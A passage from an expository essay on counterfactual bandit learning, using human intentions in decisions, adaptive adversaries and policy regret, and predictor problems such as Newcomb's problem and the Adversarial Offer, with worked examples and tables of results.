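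The simulation ran the store for 5,000 runs of ten days each, and the results were averaged over 1,000 repetitions. Standard UCBVI, which ignores the manager, kept losing reward at a steady rate compared with the best policy that uses the manager's intention. The counterfactual version's total loss grew more and more slowly. Based on the table above, ignoring the manager lowers the expected reward by at least 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 a day. Over 50,000 days, that is at least 4,000 fewer profitable days than the 45,000 expected under the best policy.

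Their theorem limits the regret of counterfactual UCBVI, against the same policy, to

C · H^(3/2) · √(|S| · K · T log T),

where H is the number of steps in a run, |S| the number of states, K the number of actions, T the number of runs and C an unspecified constant. The growth with T is what one would hope for, but the formula seems to lack a factor of √K. With one state and one step, it gives a limit proportional to √K, while their own theorem for that case gives K. The learner has to fill in a cell for every pair of intention and action, so the larger figure is more plausible. For a store with two actions, the difference is small.

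### Can the machine do without the person?

In the store, the manager has the impulse and a machine makes the decision, whereas in the casino the same gambler had the impulse and overruled it. This avoids the objection that a program has no hidden reasons for its own choices, because the hidden reasons belong to the manager.

In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) argue that machines that ignore human advice end up with worse policies, even when the person's decisions are less accurate than the machine's own. They note that earlier research mostly involved people during training. Their argument also applies to machines that have finished learning, because no amount of training lets a machine see what only the person can see when the decision is made. But as with a single decision, the advice helps only if it sometimes changes which action is best.

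Relying on a person's intention also makes the machine less autonomous, since someone has to be there to form that intention. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and set a budget δ that limits the share of time in which the machine may use the person's intention. For example, a self-driving car might ask the driver for input during at most 10% of the journey.

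The machine then decides in two stages. First, it observes the state and chooses whether to consult the person. Next, it chooses an action based on the state and, if it consulted the person, their intention.

To find the best such policy, the planner works out how often each combination of state, intention, action and consultation should occur. Without a budget, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and the budget adds one more linear constraint. But the machine's decision to consult can't depend on an intention it hasn't received yet, and if it doesn't consult, its action can't depend on that intention either. These conditions involve ratios of the unknown frequencies, so the problem is no longer linear or convex. Bareinboim and colleagues solved it by relaxation, replacing it with an easier problem that approximates it.

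The store simulations used budgets that allowed consultation on 10%, 50% and 90% of days. Each consultation raises that day's expected profit from 0.82 to 0.90, so the discounted totals should be 8.28, 8.6 and 8.92. The results matched this pattern, with little improvement at 10% and almost the full benefit at 90%. But the planner can't gain by choosing which days to consult, because consultation is equally useful every day. If the manager's intention mattered only when the store was empty, and that happened 10% of the time, a 10% budget would capture the whole benefit.

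The method also relies on the manager deciding as before. A manager who realized that the machine always does the opposite might start asking for the opposite of what they want. The machine would then carry out the manager's real wishes, and the store would make a profit on 10% of days until the machine relearned what the requests meant.

### Asking doctors what they would have prescribed

Forney and Bareinboim propose adding a step to ordinary randomized trials to collect doctors' intentions without interfering with anyone's work. Before or after the trial, doctors who would normally treat such patients read each participant's file and state which treatment they would have chosen. They must not know which treatment the patient received, how it turned out or what the other doctors answered. The trial doesn't change, so researchers could add this step to one that has already finished.

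Researchers can then compare patients whose assigned treatment matched a doctor's intention with patients for whom it differed. They can also combine the intentions of several doctors. In the earlier example of two physicians, the first one's intentions seemed useless, and acting on the second one's raised recovery only from 70% to 72.5%. Together, their intentions give this table, in which bold marks the better drug:

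| First physician intends | Second physician intends | Recovery on drug A | Recovery on drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 70% | **90%** |
| A | B | **70%** | 50% |
| B | A | **80%** | 70% |
| B | B | 60% | **70%** |

The four situations are equally common, so choosing the better drug in each gives a recovery rate of 77.5%. Knowing the hidden facts directly would not raise this rate, because each pair of intentions identifies exactly one kind of patient. For example, when both physicians intend drug A, the patient should get drug B.

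Because most doctors will not differ this conveniently, Forney and Bareinboim group doctors whose intentions agree across the same patients. A second doctor who always agrees with the first adds no information. They simulated a trial of 10,000 patients with three doctors of these two types, who made random errors 4% of the time. A recommender then advised on 10,000 new patients using the intentions of ten new doctors. Some versions of the recommender first gave these doctors a questionnaire with 20 cases from the trial to find out each one's type.

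| Recommender | Mean regret over 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Treats every doctor as different | 153.52 |
| Learns the groups as it goes | 68.13 |
| Learns the groups, with 20 random trial cases | 67.28 |
| Learns the groups, with 20 selected trial cases | 46.78 |

Regret here is the number of recoveries missed compared with someone who knows the hidden facts and always gives the better drug. Always prescribing the same drug would miss about 750 recoveries. Grouping the doctors removes more than half of the first recommender's regret. The questionnaire helps only when its cases are chosen well, for example by picking cases on which doctors of the same type agree.

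The doctors and patients were simulated, and the simulation gave the doctors' intentions directly to the recommender. A real doctor who reads a file may intend something different from one who meets the patient. A trial's records might also omit the patient's apparent wealth and requests, which guided the doctors in the example.

### When nobody may overrule the patient

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) raise a more basic objection in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*. Learning how rewards depend on a person's intention requires sometimes acting against that intention, and overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical.

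The objection is strongest in everyday care, where letting chance override a doctor's judgment would be hard to defend. It is weaker in a randomized trial, whose participants have already agreed to let chance decide their treatment. Forney and Bareinboim's recommender also leaves the final decision to the doctor, but their simulation assumes that every patient gets the recommended treatment.

Della Penna and colleagues assume the opposite. Their algorithm recommends a treatment, the patient chooses whether to follow the recommendation, and the algorithm observes the choice and the outcome. Some patients follow the advice, some always take the treatment, some never do, and a few may do the reverse of what is recommended. The algorithm can't distinguish these groups with certainty, because a patient who takes a recommended treatment might have taken it anyway.

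The algorithm then has to decide which treatment to credit for a good result. Crediting the one it recommended is safe, because the usual regret guarantees against the best single recommendation still hold, but patients who ignore the advice make the treatments harder to compare. Crediting the treatment the patient took can speed up learning, but hidden factors can bias the comparison. Suppose half the patients are rich and score 1 on a measure of health, and half are poor and score 0. The treatment lowers everyone's score by 0.25. Rich patients always take it, and poor patients take it only when advised to. Treated patients then average at least 0.25 and untreated patients 0, so the harmful treatment looks beneficial. Counting only the cases in which the patient followed the advice can fail in the same way.

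Since no single method is best everywhere, Della Penna and colleagues run three learners side by side, one for each way of assigning credit, and a fourth that learns which of them to use. In simulations based on data from the International Stroke Trial, this saved 9.2 more lives than assigning treatments at random, compared with 7.9 more for the best algorithm that ignored what patients actually did. The improvement is modest, but it doesn't require overruling anyone. However, the algorithm learns about a patient's inclination only after giving its advice, too late to use it for that patient.

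### Learning from records alone

Sometimes the learner can't experiment and has only records of what someone else did. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with a robot that must reach a goal. In one task, a short corridor runs beside lava. An expert who can feel the wind walks through when it is safe and waits when it isn't, so the records contain no accidents. A learner that can't feel the wind concludes that the corridor is always safe, walks in regardless of the wind, and often ends up in the lava.

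Their version of the Bellman equation also keeps track of a natural choice, this time the expert's:

Q(s, i, x) = (1 − γ) · G(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, i, x) · π(x′ | s′) · P(i′ | s′) · Q(s′, i′, x′),

where G(s) is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over s′, i′ and x′. The equation for the store picks the best x′ for each i′, but here the learner's policy π depends only on the state, because the expert will not be there when the learner acts. The expert's intention serves only to evaluate the policy correctly.

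By the consistency axiom, the records show what happens when the action taken matches the expert's choice (x = i), but not what would have happened if the expert had walked when they chose to wait. Huang and colleagues fill these gaps with the worst outcomes compatible with the records, and prove that the resulting estimate never overstates the learner's chance of reaching the goal. For complex tasks, they approximate the worst case with a neural network trained partly on examples of failure, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

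| Task | Hidden hazard | Success of the standard method | Success of the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | Wind that can push the robot into lava | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| Point maze | Three patches of swamp, each active 30% of the time | 34.7% | 100% |
| Ant maze | Two rockfall zones, each active in 40% of runs | 62.9% | 81.5% |

The standard method, contrastive reinforcement learning, takes the recorded outcomes at face value. In the point maze, its success rate is close to 0.7³ ≈ 34%, the chance that all three patches are inactive. The counterfactual method takes the detour every time. The ant maze provides weaker evidence that the counterfactual method can learn from records alone, because Huang and colleagues also trained it on crossings forced at moments when the expert would have waited.

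The safe detour around the windy corridor takes about 39 steps, compared with 13 through the corridor. The robot needs the extra steps because it acts without the expert. If it could still see the expert's intention, it could use the short route safely by walking when the expert would walk and waiting when the expert would wait.

Assuming the worst about everything the records leave out can also be too cautious. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how strong the hidden factor can be. A number Δ caps how far the factor can multiply or divide the odds of each next state. At Δ = 1, the factor has no effect. At Δ = 2, an outcome with a 50% chance overall could have a chance between 33% and 67% once the hidden factor is known. The planner then picks the policy with the best worst case within those limits.

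Lally and colleagues choose Δ by hiding each measured variable in turn, seeing how much the odds change, and using the largest change. This is reasonable only if no hidden factor matters more than the strongest measured one.

They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment in which the hidden factor is whether the patient has diabetes. Unlike the hidden factors in the store, diabetes stays the same throughout treatment, so a doctor's earlier intentions would still carry information about it, and adding only the current intention to the state would no longer be enough.

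The planner analysed records of treatment by a simulated doctor who acted optimally half the time and at random otherwise, and proposed a better policy for each record. On a scale from −10 for death to 10 for discharge, its policies improved the discounted result by an average of 7.4 for diabetic patients and 5.0 for the others. It had predicted changes of only 3.4 and −0.5, so its estimates were cautious, as intended. Each average covers only ten records, and the results varied so much that the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

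## What if the adversary adapts to the defence or predicts it?

Going against impulse works in the greedy casino because the casino set its payout rates for gamblers who follow their impulses and never changed them. If most customers started switching machines, the casino's profits would fall, and it could respond by swapping the two machines' payout rates in every condition. For a sober gambler with the lights off, M1 would then win 50% of the time and M2 10%. People who switched would again win only 15% of the time on average. Inspectors would not detect the change, because each machine would still pay out 30% of the time to recruits assigned to it at random.

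The published examples keep the payouts fixed, but the earlier formula for imperfect prediction also covers a casino that adapts. Let q now be the share of the time that the casino correctly forecasts the gambler's final decision, after any second thoughts. If it pays 15% on the forecast machine and 45% on the other, the gambler wins at the rate

0.15q + 0.45(1 − q) = 0.45 − 0.30q.

Going against impulse makes q zero if the casino still expects people to follow their impulses, but one if the casino has learned that they do the opposite.

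| Gambler's policy | Original casino | Casino that has swapped its columns | Casino that forecasts the final choice with 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the impulse | 15% | 45% | 22.5% |
| Go against the impulse | 45% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Flip a private coin | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the casino can adjust only to its customers as a group, it should swap the columns once more than half of them go against their impulses. If 80% do, customers at the swapped table win 0.45 − 0.30 × 0.8 = 21% of the time on average, although the 20% who still follow their impulses win 45% of the time. If customers split evenly, neither table brings the average below 30%.

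The learning algorithms from the earlier sections can make things worse. Counterfactual UCB is as predictable as ordinary UCB, so a casino that knows the gambler's impulses and past results can predict each choice and set that machine to pay out 15% of the time. All four cells of the gambler's table would drift towards 15%, and the algorithm would keep switching between machines that looked equally bad. The gambler could still see that something was wrong, because choosing by coin flip would win 30% of the time.

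### A private coin

If the gambler chooses by flipping a coin that the casino cannot see or predict, q is one half and the win rate is 30%, however good the casino is at reading people. The casino can also hold any gambler to 30% by flipping its own coin to decide which machine gets the lower payout, so no policy can guarantee the gambler more. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a figure that both sides can guarantee in this way is called the value of the game.

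Flipping a coin is therefore second best against the original casino, winning 15 fewer plays in every hundred than going against impulse, but it is the safe choice against a casino that adapts. In the four-machine casino, picking a machine at random guarantees 40%, compared with the 60% available while the payout rule stays fixed.

These guarantees depend on the law, because the two machines' win rates add up to 60% only if the casino has to satisfy the inspectors. Without that requirement, the casino could lower both rates, and flipping a coin would not protect the gambler. The gambler also needs a real coin, since someone who tries to act randomly without one may still be predictable. Shannon's machine beat people who could have broken even by playing at random.

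A gambler can try for the higher win rate and keep most of the safety of flipping a coin. The gambler goes against impulse until their total falls more than five wins below 30% of their plays, then flips a coin for every later play. Against the original casino, the chance that bad luck ever triggers the switch is only about one in a thousand. Against a casino that has already swapped its columns, the gambler wins about five fewer times in total than if they had used a coin from the start. A patient casino could let the gambler build up a lead of a hundred wins and then take it back, but it couldn't push the gambler much more than five wins below the coin's average.

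The gambler can also run a separate copy of EXP3 for each impulse, since its guarantee against the best single machine holds even when the rewards depend on past play. The two machines' win rates always add to 60%, so for each impulse at least one of them averages 30% or more. Over 10,000 plays divided evenly between two impulses, the bound quoted earlier limits the total shortfall to about 235 wins. The gambler can therefore expect at least 4,265 wins against the original casino and at least 2,765 against any adaptive one, while flipping a coin would average 3,000 against either.

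### Measuring regret when the rewards react

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that when the adversary is adaptive, ordinary regret describes an impossible situation in which the player makes different choices but the adversary still reacts to the original ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

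A learner can even score well on this measure by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose that playing arm A causes every arm to lose 1 in the next round, while playing arm B has no such effect. A learner that always plays A loses 1 in every round after the first, which it could have avoided by always playing B. Its regret is still close to zero, because B would also have lost 1 in any round that followed a play of A.

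Policy regret corrects this by letting the adversary react to the alternative. If f_t is the loss in round t, which may depend on every choice so far, then

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The first term is the learner's expected loss. The second is what the learner would have lost by playing the single best arm in every round, with the adversary responding to those choices. In the example, a learner that always plays A has a policy regret of nearly 1 per round.

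Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Their proof uses an adversary that sets all later losses according to the learner's first move. With two arms, the learner must have at least a one-half probability of starting with one of them. If it starts with that arm, the adversary makes both arms lose 1 in every later round; otherwise, neither arm ever loses anything. The learner's expected total loss is therefore at least half the number of later rounds, while always playing the other arm would lose nothing. Choosing the first arm at random can only reduce the chance of these losses to one half, and nothing the learner discovers later can undo that choice. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both arms have the same loss in each round.

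The same paper describes an adversary for EXP3 that runs its own copy of the algorithm and sets each arm's loss to the probability that EXP3 is about to play that arm. With two arms, these probabilities settle near one half, so EXP3 loses about half a point per round. A player who kept choosing the same arm would lose less and less, because the copied algorithm would respond to each loss by lowering that arm's probability.

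### What a limited memory allows

Learning becomes possible if the adversary reacts only to the last m choices. Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to play in batches. It picks an arm, plays it for τ rounds in a row, and then updates once, using the batch's average loss. Choices from earlier batches can affect at most the first m rounds of each batch. In the remaining rounds, the learner incurs the same loss as if it had always played that arm.

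If R(J) is the original algorithm's regret bound over J rounds, the batched version's policy regret over T rounds is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term, which covers the rounds when the adversary is still reacting to old choices, but they increase the first, because the algorithm updates less often. For EXP3, the best batch length gives a limit that grows as T^(2/3). In a game of 10,000 rounds with two arms and an adversary that remembers one round, the batches should last about 10 rounds, which gives a limit of about 2,000, or 0.2 per round. In a game of a million rounds, the limit falls to about 0.04 per round. Ordinary regret per round shrinks faster, but Dekel and others proved in 2014 that the T^(2/3) rate is unavoidable when the learner loses reward each time it changes arms.

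This guarantee can be useless to the gambler, because batching makes play more predictable. Suppose a casino sets the chance of winning at 15% on whichever machine the gambler played last and 45% on the other. These odds depend only on the previous round, so the theorem applies. A gambler who plays in batches of 10 wins between 15% and 18% of the time. Their policy regret is still zero or below, because always playing M1 or always playing M2 would win 15% of the time. Choosing by coin flip would win 30% of the time, and alternating between the machines would win 45%.

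The problem is the comparison with single arms. Arora and colleagues extend their result to policies that change arms a fixed number of times, which doesn't cover a gambler who switches machines on every play. A learner facing this casino needs a comparison that includes policies that respond to recent history and policies that randomize.

### Opponents that react to a whole policy

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) allows such comparisons. In these games, the learner and the adversary each see only part of the situation, and each episode lasts several steps. A policy specifies what the learner does after every possible history, and it may be randomised. The adversary's behaviour depends on the learner's last m policies.

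The algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment and the adversary's reactions that fit the data. It picks the policy with the best result under any one of these models and uses it for a stretch of episodes. It discards the first m − 1 episodes of each stretch, while the adversary is still adjusting. The maximum length of a stretch doubles each time, but the algorithm stops early if the results contradict the model it used to choose the policy.

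Early stopping is essential. Without it, an untested policy can look so promising that the learner commits to it for a very long stretch, then does the same with the next one. In an example constructed to show this, a learner without early stopping lost 0.25 points in every episode, however long the game was, while the average loss with early stopping had fallen to 0.10 by 32,768 episodes.

Arora proves that the full algorithm's policy regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. No algorithm can improve on that growth rate, even when the adversary never reacts. The rate is slower than the earlier theorem's T^(2/3), but that theorem covers adversaries with limited memory that can otherwise change their losses arbitrarily from round to round, while the new one covers only adversaries whose reaction rule stays the same.

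The new theorem also assumes that a small change in the learner's policy produces only a small change in the adversary's response. That excludes a casino that always puts the low payout on the machine a gambler is more likely to play, because it would swap the payouts if the gambler's chance of playing one machine rose from 49% to 51%. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden situation, and the planning step is generally too slow to compute. The result shows how much data a learner needs to do well against an opponent whose responses change gradually, but it is not a practical defence against the worst opponents.

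#### Classifying digits against an adversary

Arora tested the algorithm on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. The learner sees only which of 16 regions each image falls into after heavy compression. It has six fixed rules for guessing the digit from the region, with average accuracies ranging from 57% down to about 24%, and it chooses one for each episode. A simulated adversary looks at the last four rules used and shows more of the digits that those rules tend to get wrong. The learner also receives a penalty of 0.15 whenever the last four rules are not all the same, to represent the harm from an adversary that has not yet settled.

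| Method | Policy regret over 16,384 episodes | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Long commitments with early stopping | 207 | 1.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, exploring 10% of the time | 987 | 6% |
| The same long commitments without early stopping | 1,844 | 11% |
| A random rule each time | 4,097 | 25% |

Regret here is the number of additional correct guesses the best single rule would have produced, given how the adversary would have responded to it. The figures are averages over ten runs.

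The two versions with long commitments give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the stopping test. Epsilon-greedy's result depends heavily on the penalty. Arora attributes the result to almost continuous switching, but a learner that explores 10% of the time and otherwise plays one favourite rule has a mixed record over its last four choices in only about 29% of episodes. The penalty alone then accounts for roughly 720 of its 987 missed guesses. With a smaller penalty, epsilon-greedy might have come much closer to the best method. The experiment uses real images but a simulated adversary, because no records exist of how an opponent would have responded to policies the learner didn't use.

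### Detecting an environment that reacts

A gambler deciding whether to flip a coin or follow the counterfactual rule would want to know whether the casino is adapting. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) proposes a test based on the learner's own rewards. The learner tries a random strategy and a predictable one, using each arm equally often in both. If the environment doesn't respond to the learner's strategy, both strategies should earn the same average reward.

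Four two-armed bandits illustrate this, each hiding one reward per round behind one of its arms. Two strategies play 1,000 rounds each. One flips a fair coin for every choice, and the other plays arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. Each bandit has a default probability of 0.4 of putting the reward behind arm 1 and 0.6 of putting it behind arm 2. It multiplies each arm's probability by e^(βp), where p is the probability that the learner plays that arm, and rescales the two so that they add up to one. A bandit with a positive β moves rewards towards the learner's likely choice, and one with a negative β moves them away.

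The rule implies these long-run win rates:

| Bandit | β | Fair coin | Playing arm 1 | Playing arm 2 | Average of the two fixed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| B, friendly | 1 | 50% | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| C, adversarial | −1 | 50% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| D, very adversarial | −2 | 50% | 8% | 17% | 13% |

The learner can't tell the bandits apart by flipping a fair coin, because the coin gives them nothing to react to. The bandits differ clearly under the predictable strategy, and about 40 rounds of each strategy would usually be enough to tell bandit C from bandit A.

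The best strategy also depends on the bandit. Always choosing arm 2 is best against bandits A and B. Against bandit C, it wins only 36% of the time, while choosing arm 2 on a random 60% of rounds wins about 51%. A learner that treats every environment as hostile would therefore lose a lot of reward in a friendly one, where predictable choices earn more.

Ortega and Legg also describe a more general test using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. If someone already knows which arm the learner pulled, finding out the strategy behind that pull should not help them guess where the reward was. If it does help, the environment must have had information about the learner's private strategy.

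The comparison needs care in the greedy casino. Always playing M1 and flipping a coin both win 30%, so the casino looks indifferent. But following every impulse wins 15% and going against every impulse wins 45%, which makes the casino look reactive even though its payout table never changes. This happens because the impulse and the payout both depend on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. To find out whether the casino is also adapting, the gambler would have to keep going against impulse and see whether the 45% win rate lasts, since an adaptive casino would eventually lower it. Even this test can't rule out an adversary that behaves well until the stakes rise.

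### A seller who predicts the buyer

A predictor can respond before gamblers switch, whereas an adaptive casino has to see them switch first. Philosophers have studied predictors since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

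Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already in them and taking both always adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find a million dollars in it. Causal decision theorists get less money on average, but they can reply that the predictor offered them a worse set of boxes.

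In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case meant to rule out that reply, because the person could have walked away without losing anything. In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both of them know that her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer cares only about her average monetary gain and has no way to randomise her choice that the seller can't predict.

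Whichever box the buyer picks, it contains $3 only if the seller's prediction was wrong. The average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Refusing both boxes costs nothing, so a buyer who wants money should refuse.

Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends buying. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities, before choosing, that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be the probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money if she predicted anything other than a purchase of box 1, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2, the chance is p₀ + p₁. These two chances add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a chance of one half or more. To the buyer, that box seems worth at least

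0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Under the theory, the buyer can't lower this figure by counting the choice of the box as evidence that it is empty. Once the buyer has paid, the purchase does count as ordinary evidence, and the buyer agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller can profit with much less than 75% accuracy. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. A buyer then loses 5.5 cents on average, while at least one box still appears to be worth 5 cents more than its price. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

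#### Paying to avoid the offer

In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she proposes to cancel the offer for 20 cents. A buyer who follows causal decision theory knows on Monday that they will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. They can't bind themselves to refuse, so they pay. They lose 20 cents for certain, although refusing on both days would have cost nothing.

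Many decision theorists accept that a person's plans can change over time for good reason. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would promise to take one box if asked before the prediction, but would take both if choosing afterwards, because only an earlier promise can affect the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this justification doesn't apply here. The seller has made her prediction before Monday, so nothing relevant changes between the two decisions, and the plan changes only because the theory treats today's choice differently from tomorrow's.

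### Can the buyer escape?

Defenders of causal decision theory could not plausibly deny that people's choices can be predicted, given how little accuracy the seller needs. They would be wrong to deny it for a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has, because she can run the program and see what it does.

**Flipping a coin** works against a seller who can predict only deliberate choices. If she expects a purchase, one box is full, and a coin finds it half the time, for an average gain of 50 cents. But she may be able to predict that the buyer will use a coin, even if she can't predict how it will land. She could then leave both boxes empty:

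| Buyer | Average result if the seller always fills at least one box | Average result if she leaves both empty whenever she expects a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a box deliberately | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Flips a coin between the boxes | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 |

(The −$1.00 assumes that she always recognizes when the buyer will use a coin.)

In the casino, the law prevents this by requiring the two machines' win rates to add up to 60%. The seller has no such obligation, so the buyer's safe choice is to refuse.

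Causal decision theory also gives the buyer little reason to flip the coin. Flipping a coin to pick between two boxes can't look better than choosing the box that looks better, so a buyer who follows the theory is at best indifferent to flipping it. An indifferent buyer could always pick the first box on the list, which would still follow the theory and lose money.

A seller who leaves the boxes empty when they predict a coin flip may not make money from a causal decision theorist, because a buyer who expects empty boxes will refuse to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore describe a seller who removes the money after seeing the buyer toss the coin. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so causal decision theory advises against it, and the buyer goes back to picking a box deliberately.

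The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's reply is to have the buyer **deliberate until the choice is stable**. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he objects that the argument uses the buyer's beliefs from before deliberation. On the version of the theory he prefers, an option has to look best at the moment of choice, when the buyer's own inclination is already part of the evidence. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) describes how this kind of deliberation can keep changing course because of what it has revealed so far. The standard example is a man who meets Death in Damascus and considers fleeing to another city, knowing that Death has probably predicted where he will go.

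The arithmetic shows how this works with the boxes. Let c be the buyer's current probability of ending up with box 1, and suppose that a wrong prediction always names the other box. Box 1 is then full with probability

0.25c + 0.75(1 − c) = 0.75 − 0.5c.

If the buyer leans fully towards box 1, box 1 has a 25% chance of being full and box 2 a 75% chance, so the buyer starts to prefer box 2. Likewise, a buyer who leans fully towards box 2 starts to prefer box 1. The only stable point is c = 0.5, where each box seems to have an even chance of containing $3. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer gains 50 cents on average, more than someone who refuses.

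This reply works under the same condition as the coin. If the seller can foresee with 75% accuracy which box an undecided buyer will end up taking, the buyer again loses 25 cents. Schwarz accepts that no choice or state of indecision is then stable, but adds that refusing still seems better than buying. An earlier discussion, *Dicing with death*, considers whether decision theory might recommend nothing in such cases or need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. A rule that favoured refusing would protect the buyer, but the protection would no longer come from the theory alone.

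**Committing to a plan** avoids only the Monday loss of 20 cents. A buyer who on Tuesday follows the plan they would have chosen on Monday has no reason to pay it, since planning to refuse everything is better. If there is only one decision, the plan and the choice are the same, so the buyer still picks a box.

**Assuming the worst** does better. The buyer can consider several sets of probabilities rather than a single set, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judge each option by its worst case. Both purchases then look bad, so the buyer refuses. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a buyer who reasons this way would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the approach keeps the central idea of causal decision theory. In the casino, the same caution leads the gambler to use the private coin, whose worst case is 30%. But a cautious gambler never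 gets the 45% that the original casino would have given.

**Risk aversion** might also lead a buyer to refuse the boxes. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, discusses a related puzzle with a safe option and argues that causal decision theory recommends the risky choice only to someone who is neutral about risk. But the buyer would have to be very risk-averse to refuse the boxes. A seller with 75% accuracy still makes a profit if the prize is $3.99, so the buyer would have to turn down what looks like an even chance of gaining $2.99 or losing $1. At 90% accuracy, the seller could raise the prize to nearly $10. Someone who refused bets this attractive would also refuse many good bets that nobody had rigged.

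Finally, the buyer could give up causal decision theory for evidential decision theory, which recommends refusing the boxes because choosing one is evidence that it is empty. But earning more in one example doesn't settle which theory is right. In a 2024 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), Brian Weatherson argues that for almost any two theories there are cases in which each does better than the other. He describes one such case, a series of choices in which someone who follows evidential decision theory predictably earns less.

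In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each favoured functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were also setting the output of every accurate prediction of its choice, so it refuses the boxes. Reinforcement learning on games between copies of a model made Kimi K2.6 3.4 times as likely to endorse causal decision theory. These results come from questions about theories, and a model might buy or refuse a box whichever theory it endorses.

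### What the impulse is worth against a predictor

The counterfactual decision criterion uses the impulse as evidence but treats the final choice as an intervention, so it handles a predictor much as causal decision theory does. If the seller can foresee only the buyer's impulse, she puts $3 in the box she predicts the buyer isn't drawn to. A buyer who follows the criterion switches boxes and finds the money 75% of the time, for an average gain of $1.25. If the seller foresees the switch with the same accuracy, the buyer loses an average of 25 cents.

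Collecting data by counterfactual randomization can hide this danger. Suppose the buyer faces the offer many times and at first picks a box by flipping a coin. If the seller always fills one box and can't foresee the coin flips, the buyer makes an average profit of 50 cents from either box, whichever one the buyer was inclined to pick. That average is correct while the buyer keeps flipping coins, but once the buyer starts choosing deliberately, the seller can predict the choice and the profit becomes a loss.

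Trial and error would reveal the problem. An epsilon-greedy learner that recorded the results of its deliberate purchases would find that buying either box loses 25 cents on average and refusing loses nothing, so it would mostly stop buying. It would need to keep these purchases separate from the random ones it made while exploring, because the seller can't predict those and they would make the boxes look better than they are.
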